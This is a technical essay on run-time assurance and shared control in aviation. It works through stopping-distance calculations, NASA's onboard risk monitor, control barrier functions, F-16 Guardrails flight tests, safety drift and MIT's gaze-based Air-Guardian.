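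In *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes*, a report for NASA, Peterson, DeVore and colleagues (2020) planned the certification of an automatic landing function for an imaginary five-seat air taxi. They counted 880 software activities with conventional methods and 848 with run-time assurance, about 4 percent fewer. Run-time assurance saved more work when the landing software was later updated, because the monitor did not have to be verified again. In one scenario, the number of activities fell by a factor of up to seven. They also warn that defining the monitor's boundaries takes substantial effort, which a count of activities does not measure. The saving on updates matters most for full automation, where a company may revise its autopilot often. With a human pilot, the monitor has to be justified by safety.

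### Finding the last safe moment

Suppose a drone flies towards a wall at 15 metres per second. It can brake at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 0.3 seconds to react, and its estimate of its own position may be wrong by 2 metres. If *v* is the speed, *t* the reaction time, *a* the braking and *e* the position error, the distance it needs is

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a* + *e*

The drone travels 4.5 metres before it starts to brake and another 22.5 metres while braking. With 2 metres added for position error, the takeover has to begin at least 29 metres from the wall. The table gives the same calculation at other speeds, with all distances in metres.

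| Speed (m/s) | Reaction | Braking | Position error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 6 |
| 10 | 3 | 10 | 2 | 15 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 22.5 | 2 | 29 |
| 20 | 6 | 40 | 2 | 48 |

Braking distance grows with the square of speed. A drone that flies twice as fast takes twice as long to stop, and its average speed while stopping is also twice as high, so it travels four times as far. The reaction distance only doubles and the position error stays the same, so the total of all three rises a little more than threefold when speed increases from 10 to 20 metres per second.

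Reaction time matters most when the backup is a person. If a pilot needed two seconds to notice a warning and start braking, the drone would need 54.5 metres at 15 metres per second. A margin designed for a computer is therefore too small for a system that only warns the pilot.

Regulators calculate safety margins in a similar way. Dronedesk's *Drone flight geography calculator*, which follows a method from the German aviation authority, adds separate allowances for errors in satellite positioning, position holding and the map. It then adds the reaction distance and a braking distance. The braking distance depends on how far the aircraft tilts, because a multirotor brakes by leaning back. Braking at 5 metres per second squared takes a tilt of about 27 degrees.

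The same calculation can give a speed limit instead of a distance. Bansal, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing*, use it to find how fast an air taxi may descend if it must be able to stop within the range of its obstacle sensor. With *D* for the distance available and the other letters as before, the highest safe speed is

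*v* = √((*at*)² + 2*aD*) − *at*

If the drone in the example could reliably detect the wall only within 15 metres, it would have 13 metres left after the position error, and the formula would limit its speed to 10 metres per second.

Reliable detection also depends on the obstacle's size. Bansal and colleagues used lidar and a conventional geometric algorithm in their safety layer because nobody can yet fully verify a neural network that recognises obstacles. The algorithm is certain to find an object only if neighbouring laser beams hit it. With beams one degree apart, an object 29 metres away has to be about a metre across. A power cable is far too thin, so a guarantee against hitting buildings does not cover wires.

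### Wind, a weak battery and a failed motor

The example assumes that the drone can always brake at 5 metres per second squared, but several things can prevent this. A tailwind that raises the ground speed from 15 to 18 metres per second increases the stopping distance to about 40 metres, and the wind adds to that distance by pushing the drone along while it brakes.

A weak battery or failed motor reduces thrust, and a small loss of thrust can greatly reduce braking. A multirotor tilted at 27 degrees needs about 12 percent more thrust than its weight to hold its height. If that is the most its motors can produce, and a weak battery then cuts the surplus to 5 percent, the drone can no longer tilt as far without sinking. Its braking falls to about 3.1 metres per second squared, and the total distance rises from 29 to about 42 metres.

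In a vertical descent, the aircraft can brake only with the thrust left over after supporting its weight. Bansal and colleagues' simulated air taxi could brake at 4.69 metres per second squared in ideal conditions. With a wind of 6 metres per second, 10 percent more weight and two failed engines, they estimated that it could brake at only 1.34 metres per second squared. Stopping from a descent of 10 metres per second would then take about 37 metres instead of 11.

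If a designer assumes these worst conditions on every flight, the aircraft has to descend very slowly. Bansal and colleagues instead estimated the available braking in flight, by comparing how the aircraft moved with how it should have moved. The software kept a list of recent estimates and used the lowest. In a simulated landing from 100 metres in a moderate wind, the aircraft came down in 34 percent less time than under the worst-case assumption, and no simulated landing ended in a collision.

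The aircraft can fly faster this way, but the safety guarantee is weaker. If a motor fails while the aircraft is descending at its highest permitted speed, the safe speed drops at once, but the aircraft takes time to slow down. Until it has slowed, it may be unable to stop for an obstacle at the edge of its sensor's range. Bansal and colleagues point out that a collision would also require an obstacle to be there at that moment. For an aircraft with passengers, a reasonable compromise would be to assume a failed motor at all times and estimate only the wind and weight in flight.

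### States from which recovery is still possible

When the drone is 20 metres from the wall at 15 metres per second, it may not yet have breached its minimum distance. But it needs 27 metres to react and brake, even if its position estimate is exact, so it can no longer stop in time. It has left the set of *recoverable states*, the combinations of position, speed and aircraft condition from which the recovery function can still avoid the hazard. A monitor that waited for an actual breach would always act too late, so it has to trigger the takeover when it predicts one.

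Peterson and colleagues define the moment of takeover with three nested regions. The largest contains every state that the designers count as safe, after an allowance for measurement error. The middle one contains the states from which the recovery function can bring the aircraft to a stable condition within a set time without leaving the largest region. The smallest contains the states from which recovery will still be possible at the monitor's next check, whatever the main controller does in the meantime. The monitor takes over as soon as the aircraft leaves the smallest region.

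How often the monitor checks therefore affects when it must act. Suppose the pilot in the example might accelerate towards the wall at 5 metres per second squared until the next check. A monitor that checks every half second has to take over 46 metres from the wall, while one that checks every tenth of a second can wait until about 32 metres. If the pilot meant to brake at 40 metres, the slower monitor would cause an *unneeded takeover* (one that happens although the pilot would have stayed safe without it), but the faster monitor would not.

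The monitor can also test the pilot's current command instead of the worst that the pilot might do. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the rule for a simple switch of this kind. The software predicts the aircraft's state one time step ahead under the requested command. If that state is in the safe set, the command passes through unchanged. Otherwise, the backup controller's command replaces it.

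For this rule to prevent a crash, the safe set must contain only states from which the aircraft can recover. Engineers can sometimes calculate that set in advance, but *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that simulating the recovery on board is often easier for a complicated aircraft. Designers choose a small set of conditions in which the backup controller can keep the aircraft safe indefinitely, such as a hover well away from obstacles. The software then simulates the backup controller from the aircraft's current state. If the whole simulated path is safe and ends in one of those conditions, the aircraft can still recover. Barrier functions, which adjust a command gradually instead of replacing it, depend on similar sets.

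ASTM's ground-collision example and the system in the F-16 fighter work in the same way. The software predicts one or more escape paths from the aircraft's speed, bank angle and response time, and compares them with a terrain map. The prediction's accuracy depends on the model of the aircraft. If the model assumes that every motor works and one has failed, the simulated recovery may succeed where the real one would not. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* therefore suggests simulating the full range of possible outcomes when conditions are uncertain, which enlarges the margin again.

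Full automation has an advantage here. An autopilot can give the monitor its planned path, while a pilot's intentions are mostly unknown beyond the current stick position. A wide margin also does less harm when there is no pilot to interrupt, because it mainly slows the trip. But an air taxi has to land between buildings, and it cannot use the landing pad if its margin is wider than the gap.

### NASA's onboard risk monitor

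A real aircraft has to deal with several hazards at once. *Design and Testing of an Approach to Automated In-Flight Safety Risk Management* (Ancel, Young and colleagues, 2022) describes a NASA system that watches for several kinds of danger and chooses a response. *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities* (Ancel, Moore and colleagues, 2024) reports what happened when the system took control of a drone with eight motors.

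The monitor ran on computers separate from the drone's commercial autopilot. If it detected a hazard, it commanded the autopilot to switch flight modes. It never controlled the motors directly. The table lists the main triggers and responses described in the 2024 paper.

| Hazard | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Poor satellite navigation | Satellite count or position uncertainty reaches a failure level, set at 6 satellites and 10 metres | Land immediately |
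| Low battery | Less than 200 seconds of flight left | Land immediately |
| Leaving the permitted area | The drone would fall outside it after a total loss of power | Land immediately |
| Lost radio link to the pilot | Control signal below its minimum | Fly to an assigned landing point |
| Obstacle | Closer than 50 feet (about 15 metres) | Hover |
| Possible loss of control | Depends on its likelihood and the danger to people below | Continue, fly to the landing point or land immediately |

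For the last hazard, the software estimated the chance of losing control from the wind and the health of the autopilot, battery and motors. It then predicted where the drone would fall and used population data to estimate the chance of a casualty. In a test flight in March 2022, the estimated chance of a casualty fell to zero at one point because the building below would have sheltered the people inside, and the monitor recommended no action.

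When several alarms occurred together, an immediate landing had priority over flying to the landing point, which had priority over hovering. Before sending an order, the system checked that the autopilot could carry it out. For example, a drone with poor navigation cannot hold a hover, so that mode became unavailable.

NASA made 61 flights on which the monitor only recorded what it would have done, and then 54 on which it could act. The flights used virtual buildings and crowds. On one flight in the later series, the monitor twice commanded a hover near a building. It then diverted the drone towards a landing point because of a crowd ahead, and commanded an immediate landing over a denser crowd. Each time, a safety pilot took back control and continued to the next test. Ancel and colleagues found that the autopilot responded almost immediately in nearly all cases.

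On another flight the telemetry signal really did weaken, and the autopilot's lost-link routine acted before the monitor did. Nothing went wrong, but the drone had two systems that could each trigger a different response. NASA has since begun studying how to coordinate such systems.

The flights are good evidence that a separate computer can detect several hazards and order the planned response quickly. The evidence that this response would prevent an accident is much weaker, because the obstacles were not real, the team kept the autopilot and motors working properly, and the pilot ended each recovery early. The system also had no independent backup controller, so it could not have helped if the autopilot had become unable to fly the aircraft.

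It also fell short of the standard's ideal because NASA was developing the software that assessed risk and chose responses to a lower, non-safety-critical level, although the geofence unit, Safeguard, met NASA's requirements for safety-critical software. The team ran 92 test cases on the risk model and found a design error, which they corrected. Keeping a monitor simpler than the autopilot becomes harder as the monitor covers more hazards.

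The 50-foot threshold did not change with speed either. For the drone in the earlier example, 50 feet would be enough at speeds up to about 10 metres per second. NASA's software compared positions only twice a second, and allowing for that delay would reduce the maximum speed to about 8 metres per second.

### Choosing a recovery that does not create a second hazard

NASA's fixed order of priorities is easy to verify, but it can lead to a poor action in some locations. The monitor triggered an immediate landing while the drone was over the dense virtual crowd, in a narrow corridor between two buildings, to bring it down before it could fall out of control. If the people had been real, the drone would have come down among them with its propellers turning. The system allowed an immediate landing from any autopilot state, regardless of what was below.

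Earlier on the same flight, the monitor sent the drone towards a landing point while the drone was also too close to a building. The system ignored the order to hover, which had lower priority. Whether that is safe depends on whether the route to the landing point passes the building.

A better method would be to predict the result of every available recovery, reject those that lead to another hazard, and apply the order of priority to the rest. The monitor in ASTM's ground-collision example does part of this by continually checking which escape manoeuvres remain possible. Ancel and colleagues mention another research system that chooses a landing site according to how well the aircraft can still fly, which sites it can reach and how many people are near each one. Each addition makes the monitor more complicated, so designers may prefer to keep the choice simple and plan routes where that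 choice is safe.

Sometimes there is nowhere safe to land. The ASTM standard deals with this through *coverage*, the set of conditions in which at least one monitor can detect the problem and at least one recovery function can resolve it. An air taxi over a wide river may have an excellent battery monitor but no landing place within reach, so that part of the route has no coverage. Where there is a gap, Nagarajan and colleagues propose adding a monitor or recovery function, or prohibiting flight there. For the air taxi, that could mean adding an emergency landing site on the bank or changing the route.

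Hovering is also only a temporary solution. Bansal and colleagues' aircraft stops above an obstacle and waits for it to move or for the main software to detect it. If neither happens, a human has to intervene, perhaps remotely. Hovering drains the battery, so the aircraft can run dangerously low on energy while it waits. A pilot on board can choose somewhere else to land, but a fully automated aircraft needs another recovery function to land it, and enough energy in reserve to do so.

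The right recovery also depends on whether people are on board. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German cargo drone whose safety system ends the flight if the drone leaves its permitted area, to protect people on the ground. Designers can accept the loss of a parcel, but with passengers on board, the system would need to act much earlier to keep the aircraft from reaching the boundary.

In Peterson and colleagues' air-taxi plan, advanced software normally makes the aircraft easy to fly. If that software behaves incorrectly, the monitor switches to basic controls, and a person has to do more of the flying. They think this could be reasonable if the pilots are highly trained, know the system and are clearly told of the switch. The switch would be useless to a passenger, and even a trained pilot would lose the automation at a difficult moment.

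### Wrong maps and bad sensors

If the map leaves out a new crane, the monitor does not take over to avoid it. This is a *missed takeover*, a dangerous situation in which the machine should have acted but did not. A demolished building that is still on the map causes an unneeded takeover. An allowance of a few metres for map error covers a wall that is slightly out of place, but not one that is missing from the map. NASA's monitor loaded its obstacles at the start of the flight, so it could not account for any that appeared later. Live sensors can detect some unmapped obstacles, provided the aircraft flies slowly enough to stop within their range.

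Sensors can fail in ways that are hard to detect. The ASTM standard gives the example of a compass reading, which must lie between 0 and 360 degrees. A range check would catch a reading of 5,000 but not a compass stuck at 90. To detect the stuck compass, the input manager has to compare its reading with other sensors or with a model of how the aircraft moves, and check whether the heading changes when the aircraft turns.

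Comparing sources helps only if they are independent. Peterson and colleagues ask designers to look for any single fault that could affect both a controller and its monitor. If an autopilot and its monitor use the same faulty altimeter, the autopilot may descend too low without the monitor detecting the error. A faulty sensor can also trigger a takeover when none is needed, as happened before both Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

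Designers must also decide what happens when data stop arriving. In that case, NASA's risk software signals that it can no longer recommend a valid response. That works if a pilot can see outside and knows the protection is gone. A fully automated aircraft cannot carry on as normal without its monitor, so missing data should trigger a recovery that does not depend on those data.

Some faults appear only when systems that each work properly on their own are used together. In a draft guide begun in January 2025, ASTM (2025) noted that no standard yet offered ways to monitor such faults in flight, assess their effects and respond to them.

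### Switching back and forth

Handing control back too soon can also cause trouble. When the drone in the example has braked almost to a stop, the distance it needs has shrunk to little more than the position error, so the condition for takeover no longer holds. If control returns immediately and the pilot is still holding the stick forward, the drone accelerates, crosses the threshold and brakes again. Engineers call this repeated switching *chattering*. Every switch can also jolt the aircraft, and Peterson and colleagues want designers to check whether the switching itself creates a hazard.

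The ASTM standard directs designers to prevent frequent switching but does not specify how. Designers commonly make the handback condition stricter than the takeover condition. The drone might start braking at 29 metres but return control only when it has several metres more than it needs and the pilot has released the stick. Bansal and colleagues' list of recent braking estimates has a similar effect. When the available braking falls, the speed limit drops immediately, but it rises again only after the low estimate has left the list, so gusts do not keep changing it.

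If the gap between the conditions for taking control and returning it is too wide, the machine keeps control even when the pilot is ready to fly. If repeated takeovers continue despite a reasonable gap, the problem may be the pilot or the flight controller. The 2017 edition of ASTM's standard treated repeated recoveries on one flight as a possible sign that the controller being monitored was not working properly. It also allowed a recovery function to keep control until the end of the flight. After several takeovers in a few minutes, it may be safer for the aircraft to land than to return control again.

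## Choosing how control passes between pilot and machine

When a safety monitor finds that a pilot's command would breach the margin, the aircraft needs a rule for handling that command. The machine can replace it entirely, average it with a command of its own, or change it only as much as safety requires. A rule that feels gentle to the pilot can still steer the aircraft into an obstacle that both commands were meant to avoid. Full automation removes the need to reconcile the pilot's command with the machine's, although an autopilot's commands can pass through the same kinds of filter.

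### Switching entirely to the machine

The ASTM architecture never mixes commands, so after a takeover the aircraft flies a manoeuvre that engineers have already analysed. This makes the aircraft's behaviour easier to check.

A switch that leaves the pilot as much freedom as possible acts abruptly, because it waits until the last moment from which recovery is possible, when only a hard manoeuvre will work. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a correction disregards what the person was trying to do, which can confuse them and weaken their sense of control.

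A sudden handover from autopilot to pilot can also go wrong. In *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2020) looked at autopilots that disconnect when they can no longer control the aircraft, which may return it to the pilot at the worst possible time. They propose monitoring how much of each actuator's range is left. If a control surface can move 20 degrees and the autopilot is already using 18, only a tenth remains, and the pilot should override before it runs out. In simulations with an airline pilot and several university students, this approach reduced tracking errors and left more actuator range in reserve. Designers could use the same measure to time a handback, since a startled pilot may struggle with an aircraft that needs most of its control range to stay level.

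### Averaging two safe commands

In a blend, the aircraft follows a weighted average:

*u* = *a* · *u*ₘ + (1 − *a*) · *u*ₚ

Here *u*ₘ is the machine's command, *u*ₚ is the pilot's, and *a* is the machine's share of control, between 0 and 1. This approach is attractive because neither side loses control abruptly.

Suppose a drone is flying at 5 metres per second towards a tree 20 metres ahead, and must pass at least 2 metres to one side of the trunk. The pilot steers left at 1 metre per second and the machine steers right at the same speed. The drone reaches the tree in four seconds, so either command alone would move it 4 metres to one side. If the pilot and machine share control equally, their commands cancel out and the drone hits the trunk.

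Other weights do not help much. When the drone reaches the tree, it is 8*a* − 4 metres to the right of the trunk, with negative values meaning left. Any *a* between 0.25 and 0.75 puts it closer to the trunk than the required 2 metres. The blend is safe only if one side has at least three quarters of the control, which is close to switching.

The average fails because the safe commands form two separate groups, one on each side of the tree, and a command halfway between them belongs to neither. If a wall blocks the whole path instead, every closing speed from zero up to some limit is safe, so the average of two safe speeds is also safe.

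*Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (Trautman, 2016) illustrates the problem with thought experiments and notes that it can be hard to predict when a blend will fail this way. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) describes an automatic search for situations that cause trouble for a shared-control robot arm. The search found the same failure. Collisions occurred even when the simulated person steered almost perfectly, because the person's and the robot's commands each avoided the obstacle but sometimes pointed to opposite sides of it.

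Trautman proposes considering several possible routes for both person and machine, each with a probability, and choosing the pair, one for each, that agree best. At the tree, the machine would give up its preferred route on the right for its next best one on the left. The method depends on predicting what the pilot means to do, and a wrong prediction could bring back the disagreement.

### Changing the pilot's command as little as possible

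The minimal-change rule needs only a test for whether a command is safe, not a preferred route for the machine. Engineers often build that test with a *control barrier function*, a number calculated from the aircraft's state that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge.

For a drone that must stay at least 5 metres from a wall, a suitable function is the spare distance, *h* = *d* − 5, where *d* is the distance to the wall. The drone may use up this spare distance, but it has to do so more slowly as less remains. In symbols, the rate of change of *h* must satisfy

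d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh*

The constant *γ* sets how quickly the drone may approach. If *u* is the closing speed, the spare distance shrinks at exactly that speed, so d*h*/d*t* = −*u*. With *γ* set to 0.5 per second, the condition becomes

*u* ≤ 0.5 × (*d* − 5)

As in the parallel-autonomy method for cars, the software then chooses the permitted command closest to the pilot's, here by minimising (*u* − *u*ₚ)² subject to that limit. With a single wall, it chooses the pilot's speed or the limit, whichever is lower.

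If the pilot asks for 12 metres per second, the limit starts to slow the drone when it is 29 metres away. At 25 metres the limit is 0.5 × 20, or 10 metres per second. It falls to 5 metres per second at 15 metres and to zero at 5 metres. If the pilot keeps the stick forward, the remaining distance to the 5-metre point halves about every 1.4 seconds, so in theory the drone never quite reaches it. The limit applies only to closing speed, so the pilot can back away at any speed.

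The table compares the three rules when the pilot commands 12 metres per second throughout. Under the switching rule, the machine intervenes as late as it can, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 5 metres per second squared. In the blend, the machine has half the control and commands the speed that the barrier permits. The last two columns assume that the drone changes speed instantly. All speeds are in metres per second.

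| Distance to wall (m) | Switch | Equal blend | Minimal change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 25 | 12 | 11 | 10 |
| 15 | 10 | 8.5 | 5 |
| 10 | 7.1 | 7.3 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The blended drone crosses the 5-metre limit at 6 metres per second because the pilot's unsafe command still has half the weight. Switching and minimal change both keep the drone from crossing the limit. Switching does not intervene until the drone is 23 metres away, then brakes hard. Minimal change makes small corrections at each moment, but it starts earlier and keeps the drone slower throughout the approach.

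At the tree, the calculation starts from the pilot's decision to go left. It may slow the drone or widen the turn, but it cannot average the left route with a right one. If the pilot flies straight at the trunk, the safe command closest to the pilot's may be to slow down and stop in front of the tree. That is acceptable for a multirotor, but an aeroplane cannot stop in the air, so its designers have to provide a turn.

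A filter of this kind also depends on what the machine can detect. In Trautman's example, an operator steers a robot through a waiting crowd towards a lift, having heard that the lift doors are about to open and the crowd will clear. A safeguard that rejects unsafe commands would reject this one, because the robot detects only the people in its way. Pilots also sometimes know things that the aircraft can't detect, which is one reason to let them override the filter.

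### When the aircraft cannot slow down in time

The worked example assumes the drone can change speed at will. To follow the speed limit from 12 metres per second, it would at first have to brake at 6 metres per second squared, but the drone in the table can manage only 5. It would briefly exceed the permitted speed but still stop in time, since it needs 18 metres and has 24 available.

The rule fails above 17 metres per second, because the drone cannot stop before the 5-metre limit even if it brakes fully as soon as the filter acts. At 25 metres per second, the filter first acts 55 metres from the wall, but the drone needs 70 metres to stop, so it would hit the wall.

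*Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) explains the usual remedy. A quadrotor's controller commands acceleration, which affects position only through speed, so the safety condition has to include speed as well. Engineers obtain it by applying the barrier condition twice. In the wall example, with 0.5 per second used both times, the acceleration towards the wall may not exceed

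0.25 × (*d* − 5) − *v*

where *v* is the current closing speed. A negative result means that the drone must brake. A drone approaching at a steady 12 metres per second now begins to slow 53 metres from the wall, and its braking peaks at about 2.2 metres per second squared. The gentler braking costs the pilot 24 metres of unrestricted flight. Engineers must still check that the aircraft can produce the braking the formula asks for, with a weak battery or a tailwind if necessary.

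A multirotor also has to tilt before it can brake. Liu, İdikut and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions*, observe that many filters adjust only the position command and leave a separate controller to tilt the aircraft, so the tilt may not match the filter's assumptions. Their filter calculates the turning forces on the aircraft directly, so it depends on a detailed model of the aircraft and is harder to keep as simple as a trusted backup should be.

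### Guardrails on an F-16

Blending the pilot's and machine's commands can be safe if the machine's share reaches 100% before the safety margin runs out. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports a September 2024 test of this approach on a modified F-16 with a human pilot. To the researchers' knowledge, it was the first use of control barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft.

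Their software, Guardrails, simulates a backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state. In the tests this was a level 180-degree turn. It finds the smallest margin, *h*, along the simulated path and sets the machine's share to

*a* = e^(−*βh*)

Far from any limit, *a* is close to 0 and the pilot has control. At the edge of the recoverable states, *h* is 0 and *a* is 1, so the aircraft flies only the backup manoeuvre. The constant *β* determines how late control shifts to the machine. If the blended command starts to carry the aircraft towards an obstacle, the margin *h* shrinks and the machine's share *a* grows, whereas in a fixed average that share would stay the same.

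The team completed 14 test scenarios over five flights, in which the pilot tried to break the limits. In one, the software kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet without ever taking full control, and the pilot quickly regained freedom when turning away from a limit. In another, the pilot rolled hard towards a virtual boundary for about 25 seconds while the machine's share of control stayed close to 1, and the aircraft flew along the boundary without crossing it.

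The aircraft bobbed gently when the pilot pushed against the altitude floor, because control kept shifting between the pilot and the backup manoeuvre. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the bobbing by making the machine's share of control rise more sharply, but chose not to because the pilot would have lost more control near the limit. The forces on the pilot also exceeded the 4 g limit by fractions of a g, because the software capped the command rather than the force, and the aircraft did not respond exactly as the simplified model predicted.

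In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly while the software enforced other limits. A filter protects only against the dangers its designers include, and this one did not control airspeed. Its mathematical guarantee is also based on a model that leaves out wind. Even so, these flights are stronger evidence than a simulation, since a real pilot was trying to defeat the system. In earlier work, the same method brought a quadrotor flying at more than 100 kilometres per hour to a stop before it crossed a virtual fence.

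### How people respond to each rule

Oh and colleagues, from Princeton University and Toyota Research Institute, compared two kinds of automatic intervention in a car-racing simulator with 83 participants. One filter switched to a safe command at the last moment, while the other changed the driver's command as little as possible. The study also included driving without help.

Drivers were safer and more satisfied with the minimal-change filter than with no help, and they felt no less in control. Compared with switching, they felt more in control, more comfortable and more satisfied, and were at least as safe. This is good evidence that people prefer gradual corrections in a fast vehicle. However, racing drivers want to stay near the limit, while a passenger learning to fly an air taxi may not mind an early, firm intervention. The filter also used a neural network to estimate safety, so an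 aircraft designer would struggle to certify it as the trusted part of the system.

Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026) combined blending with a barrier in *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*. Ten people in virtual reality guided a robot arm through clutter, with and without software that blended its commands with theirs. Without a barrier, blending tended to increase collisions. Applying a barrier filter after the blend reduced collisions, but they were fewest when people steered with the filter and no blending.

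The participants split between those who liked having no help and those who liked blended help with the barrier. No difference in their overall ratings was statistically significant. The results give some support for filtering the final command, whatever produced it, but little for blending as a safety measure. Blending may still make a task easier for people who have trouble steering precisely.

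People can also prefer a system that makes them feel less in control. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017), people who steered a robot with a joystick felt less in control as its autonomy increased, but they ranked the more autonomous of two control-sharing methods higher. Designers who ask pilots only about how in control they feel could therefore make the wrong choice.

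### Safety drift

A mistake by the machine does not change the distance to a wall, but some systems use limits based on how hard the pilot is working or how well pilot and machine agree, and the machine's own actions can move these limits. *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (Uzun and Yildiz, September 2026) examines what happens when the limits move.

In one system, the machine adds its help to the pilot's command. A filter changes that help as little as possible while keeping the pilot's workload within an acceptable range. Workload here is the square of the pilot's control input plus the square of its rate of change. The range has a lower limit as well as an upper one, because a pilot with too little to do may lose track of the flight.

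Suppose a fault makes the machine push the nose in one direction, a little harder every second. The aircraft leaves its proper path and the pilot works to bring it back. An earlier method calculated the filter's acceptable range from the aircraft's actual state, which the faulty push had already altered. In what is called *safety drift*, the range shifted with the aircraft, so the filter kept accepting the push that had caused the shift.

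Uzun and Yildiz address this by comparing the assisted flight with a simulated one in which a model of the pilot flies alone. The simulation starts from the aircraft's current state when the assistance switches on. The software calculates the workload range from this baseline, and another barrier limits how far the real aircraft may depart from the simulated flight. The filter can always satisfy every condition by reducing the assistance to zero, so a permitted command always exists.

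They tested the method in a computer simulation of an F-16, using a mathematical model of a pilot tracking a changing pitch target. Help began after ten seconds and either worked properly or had one of four faults. The table shows the change in tracking error compared with the modelled pilot flying alone, so a negative number is an improvement.

| Machine's help | Without the filter | With the filter |
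|---|---|---|
| Working properly | −30.2% | −12.9% |
| Drifting steadily | +13.8% | +0.9% |
| Frozen at one value | +7.5% | −0.5% |
| Reversed | +61.9% | +11.1% |
| Amplified 35 times | +76.7% | −13.3% |

The filter kept every fault from doing much harm, but it also removed more than half the benefit of good help. It changed the command 58 percent of the time even when nothing was wrong. Uzun and Yildiz directly compared the new method with the earlier one only for the drifting fault, where the earlier method's limits moved and the new method's did not.

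A real pilot would be harder to use as a baseline because the software would have to estimate what the pilot was trying to do and how that pilot would have done it alone. The simulation also had no wind, and a gust could push a real aircraft away from the baseline even when the assistance was working correctly. The method assumes a well-trained pilot whose unaided flying is stable. If the pilot is disoriented and diving towards a hillside, a filter that keeps the aircraft close to the pilot-only path would block the help that could save it. The method suits continuous assistance to a capable pilot, but an emergency takeover needs a limit that does not depend on the pilot, such as height above the ground.

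### Air-Guardian and the pilot's gaze

MIT's Air-Guardian, which Yin and colleagues first described in 2022 and revised in 2023, determined whether the pilot or the machine should fly by comparing where the pilot's attention and a neural network's attention were focused. The idea was that a pilot looking in the wrong place may be heading for trouble before the aircraft nears any physical limit.

The network learned to fly by imitating experts. For each camera image, an algorithm calculated which pixels most influenced the network's command, producing a map of its attention. An eye tracker measured the pilot's gaze. In some tests, Yin and colleagues replaced real gaze with the attention map of another network, trained to imitate a pilot. The software reduced each map to a single point, its weighted centre, and measured the distance between the two points. The guardian took over when this distance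 exceeded a threshold; otherwise the pilot flew.

As printed, Equation 2 in the paper reverses this rule, giving the guardian control when the distance is at or below the threshold and the pilot control when it is above. The inequality signs are probably a misprint, since the text describes the rule the other way round several times. But anyone who programmed the system from the equation would give control to the wrong one.

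The Air-Guardian paper also describes an optimisation that could blend the two commands according to chosen weights. In the simulator, however, control switched abruptly and completely from one to the other, and the pilot could trigger the switch with a glance.

Six people who had not trained for the task flew a simulated aeroplane through a canyon, collecting stars at waypoints. Each flew ten rounds alone and ten with the guardian. With the guardian, the collision rate fell from 46 to 23 percent, and the average score for collecting stars and staying in the air rose from 0.31 to 0.49. Yin and colleagues' network had learned from two hours of expert flying and was no better than a professional pilot. They therefore chose untrained people, so the result applies to beginners at most.

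In a real-world test, six people flew a DJI quadrotor towards a red camping chair, 16 times each from four starting points, with the guardian on for half of the flights. The network had learned from about 100 expert demonstrations recorded in woods through all four seasons. With the guardian on, the average maximum speed fell from 1.56 to 1.10 (about 30 percent), and the average maximum distance from a straight path fell from 1.03 to 0.86 (about 17 percent). The results table gives no units, and the paper does not make clear whether these flights used real gaze or the imitation network.

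Yin and colleagues treat lower speed and a straighter path as signs of lower risk. That is reasonable for a flight to a chair, but the experiment did not measure whether the guardian prevented collisions. The speed result was highly statistically significant, while the path result was borderline.

No results are reported for the network flying alone in either experiment. If the network crashes less often than the beginners, giving it control at random moments might also have reduced collisions, and the gaze measurement might have added nothing. Testing the pilot alone, the network alone and both together would help show whether the gaze measurement made a difference.

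Yin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully guarantee safety when the pilot's and network's attention match, because the guardian does not check the pilot's commands in that case. A pilot can look straight at an obstacle and still misjudge the distance. The paper's mathematical argument for the system's safety assumes that the trained network's own commands keep the aircraft safe, which is a large part of what needs proving. Yin and colleagues suggest adding physical safety limits to the optimisation.

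The pilot may be right even when their attention differs from the network's. For example, the pilot may have noticed a bird that the network missed, and a takeover would then take control from the only one reacting to it. Another possible problem is that the pilot may look away from the route once the guardian is flying, and the resulting difference in attention would keep the guardian in control.

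MIT News' *AI copilot enhances human precision for safer aviation* reports feedback suggesting an indicator, such as a bar, to show when the guardian takes control. Pilots would need one because they cannot easily tell which glance has caused a takeover.

Later work has used gaze more cautiously. *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026) studied decision support that responds to an eye tracker in a simulated drone system. Using an uncertain signal to support decisions is safer than using it to take control, because a wrong guess distracts the operator somewhat but doesn't change the flight path. The Guardrails flights offer a better model for deciding when to take control, since they measured the aircraft's predicted distance from a limit. Such a system could still use gaze to decide whether to warn the pilot earlier.

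### Link delay and the remote pilot

A remote pilot sees where the aircraft was a moment ago, and the pilot's commands take time to reach it. At 15 metres per second, a total delay of two seconds adds 30 metres to the stopping distance, not counting the pilot's reaction time.

Delay makes blending riskier, because the average combines the machine's current command with a pilot's command for an earlier position. Giving old commands less weight does not solve this. In one of Trautman's examples, the operator sees that a gap between obstacles is closing and tells the robot to go right. The order arrives late, so the blend gives it little weight, even though it contains information the robot does not yet have. The robot continues towards the gap and then has to swerve.

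A minimal-change filter on board can check a late command against the aircraft's current position, so the command should not cause a collision with anything the aircraft can detect. The command may still be pointless or confusing. A pilot who has not yet seen the filter slow the aircraft may also pull back, and then have to correct for slowing it too much.

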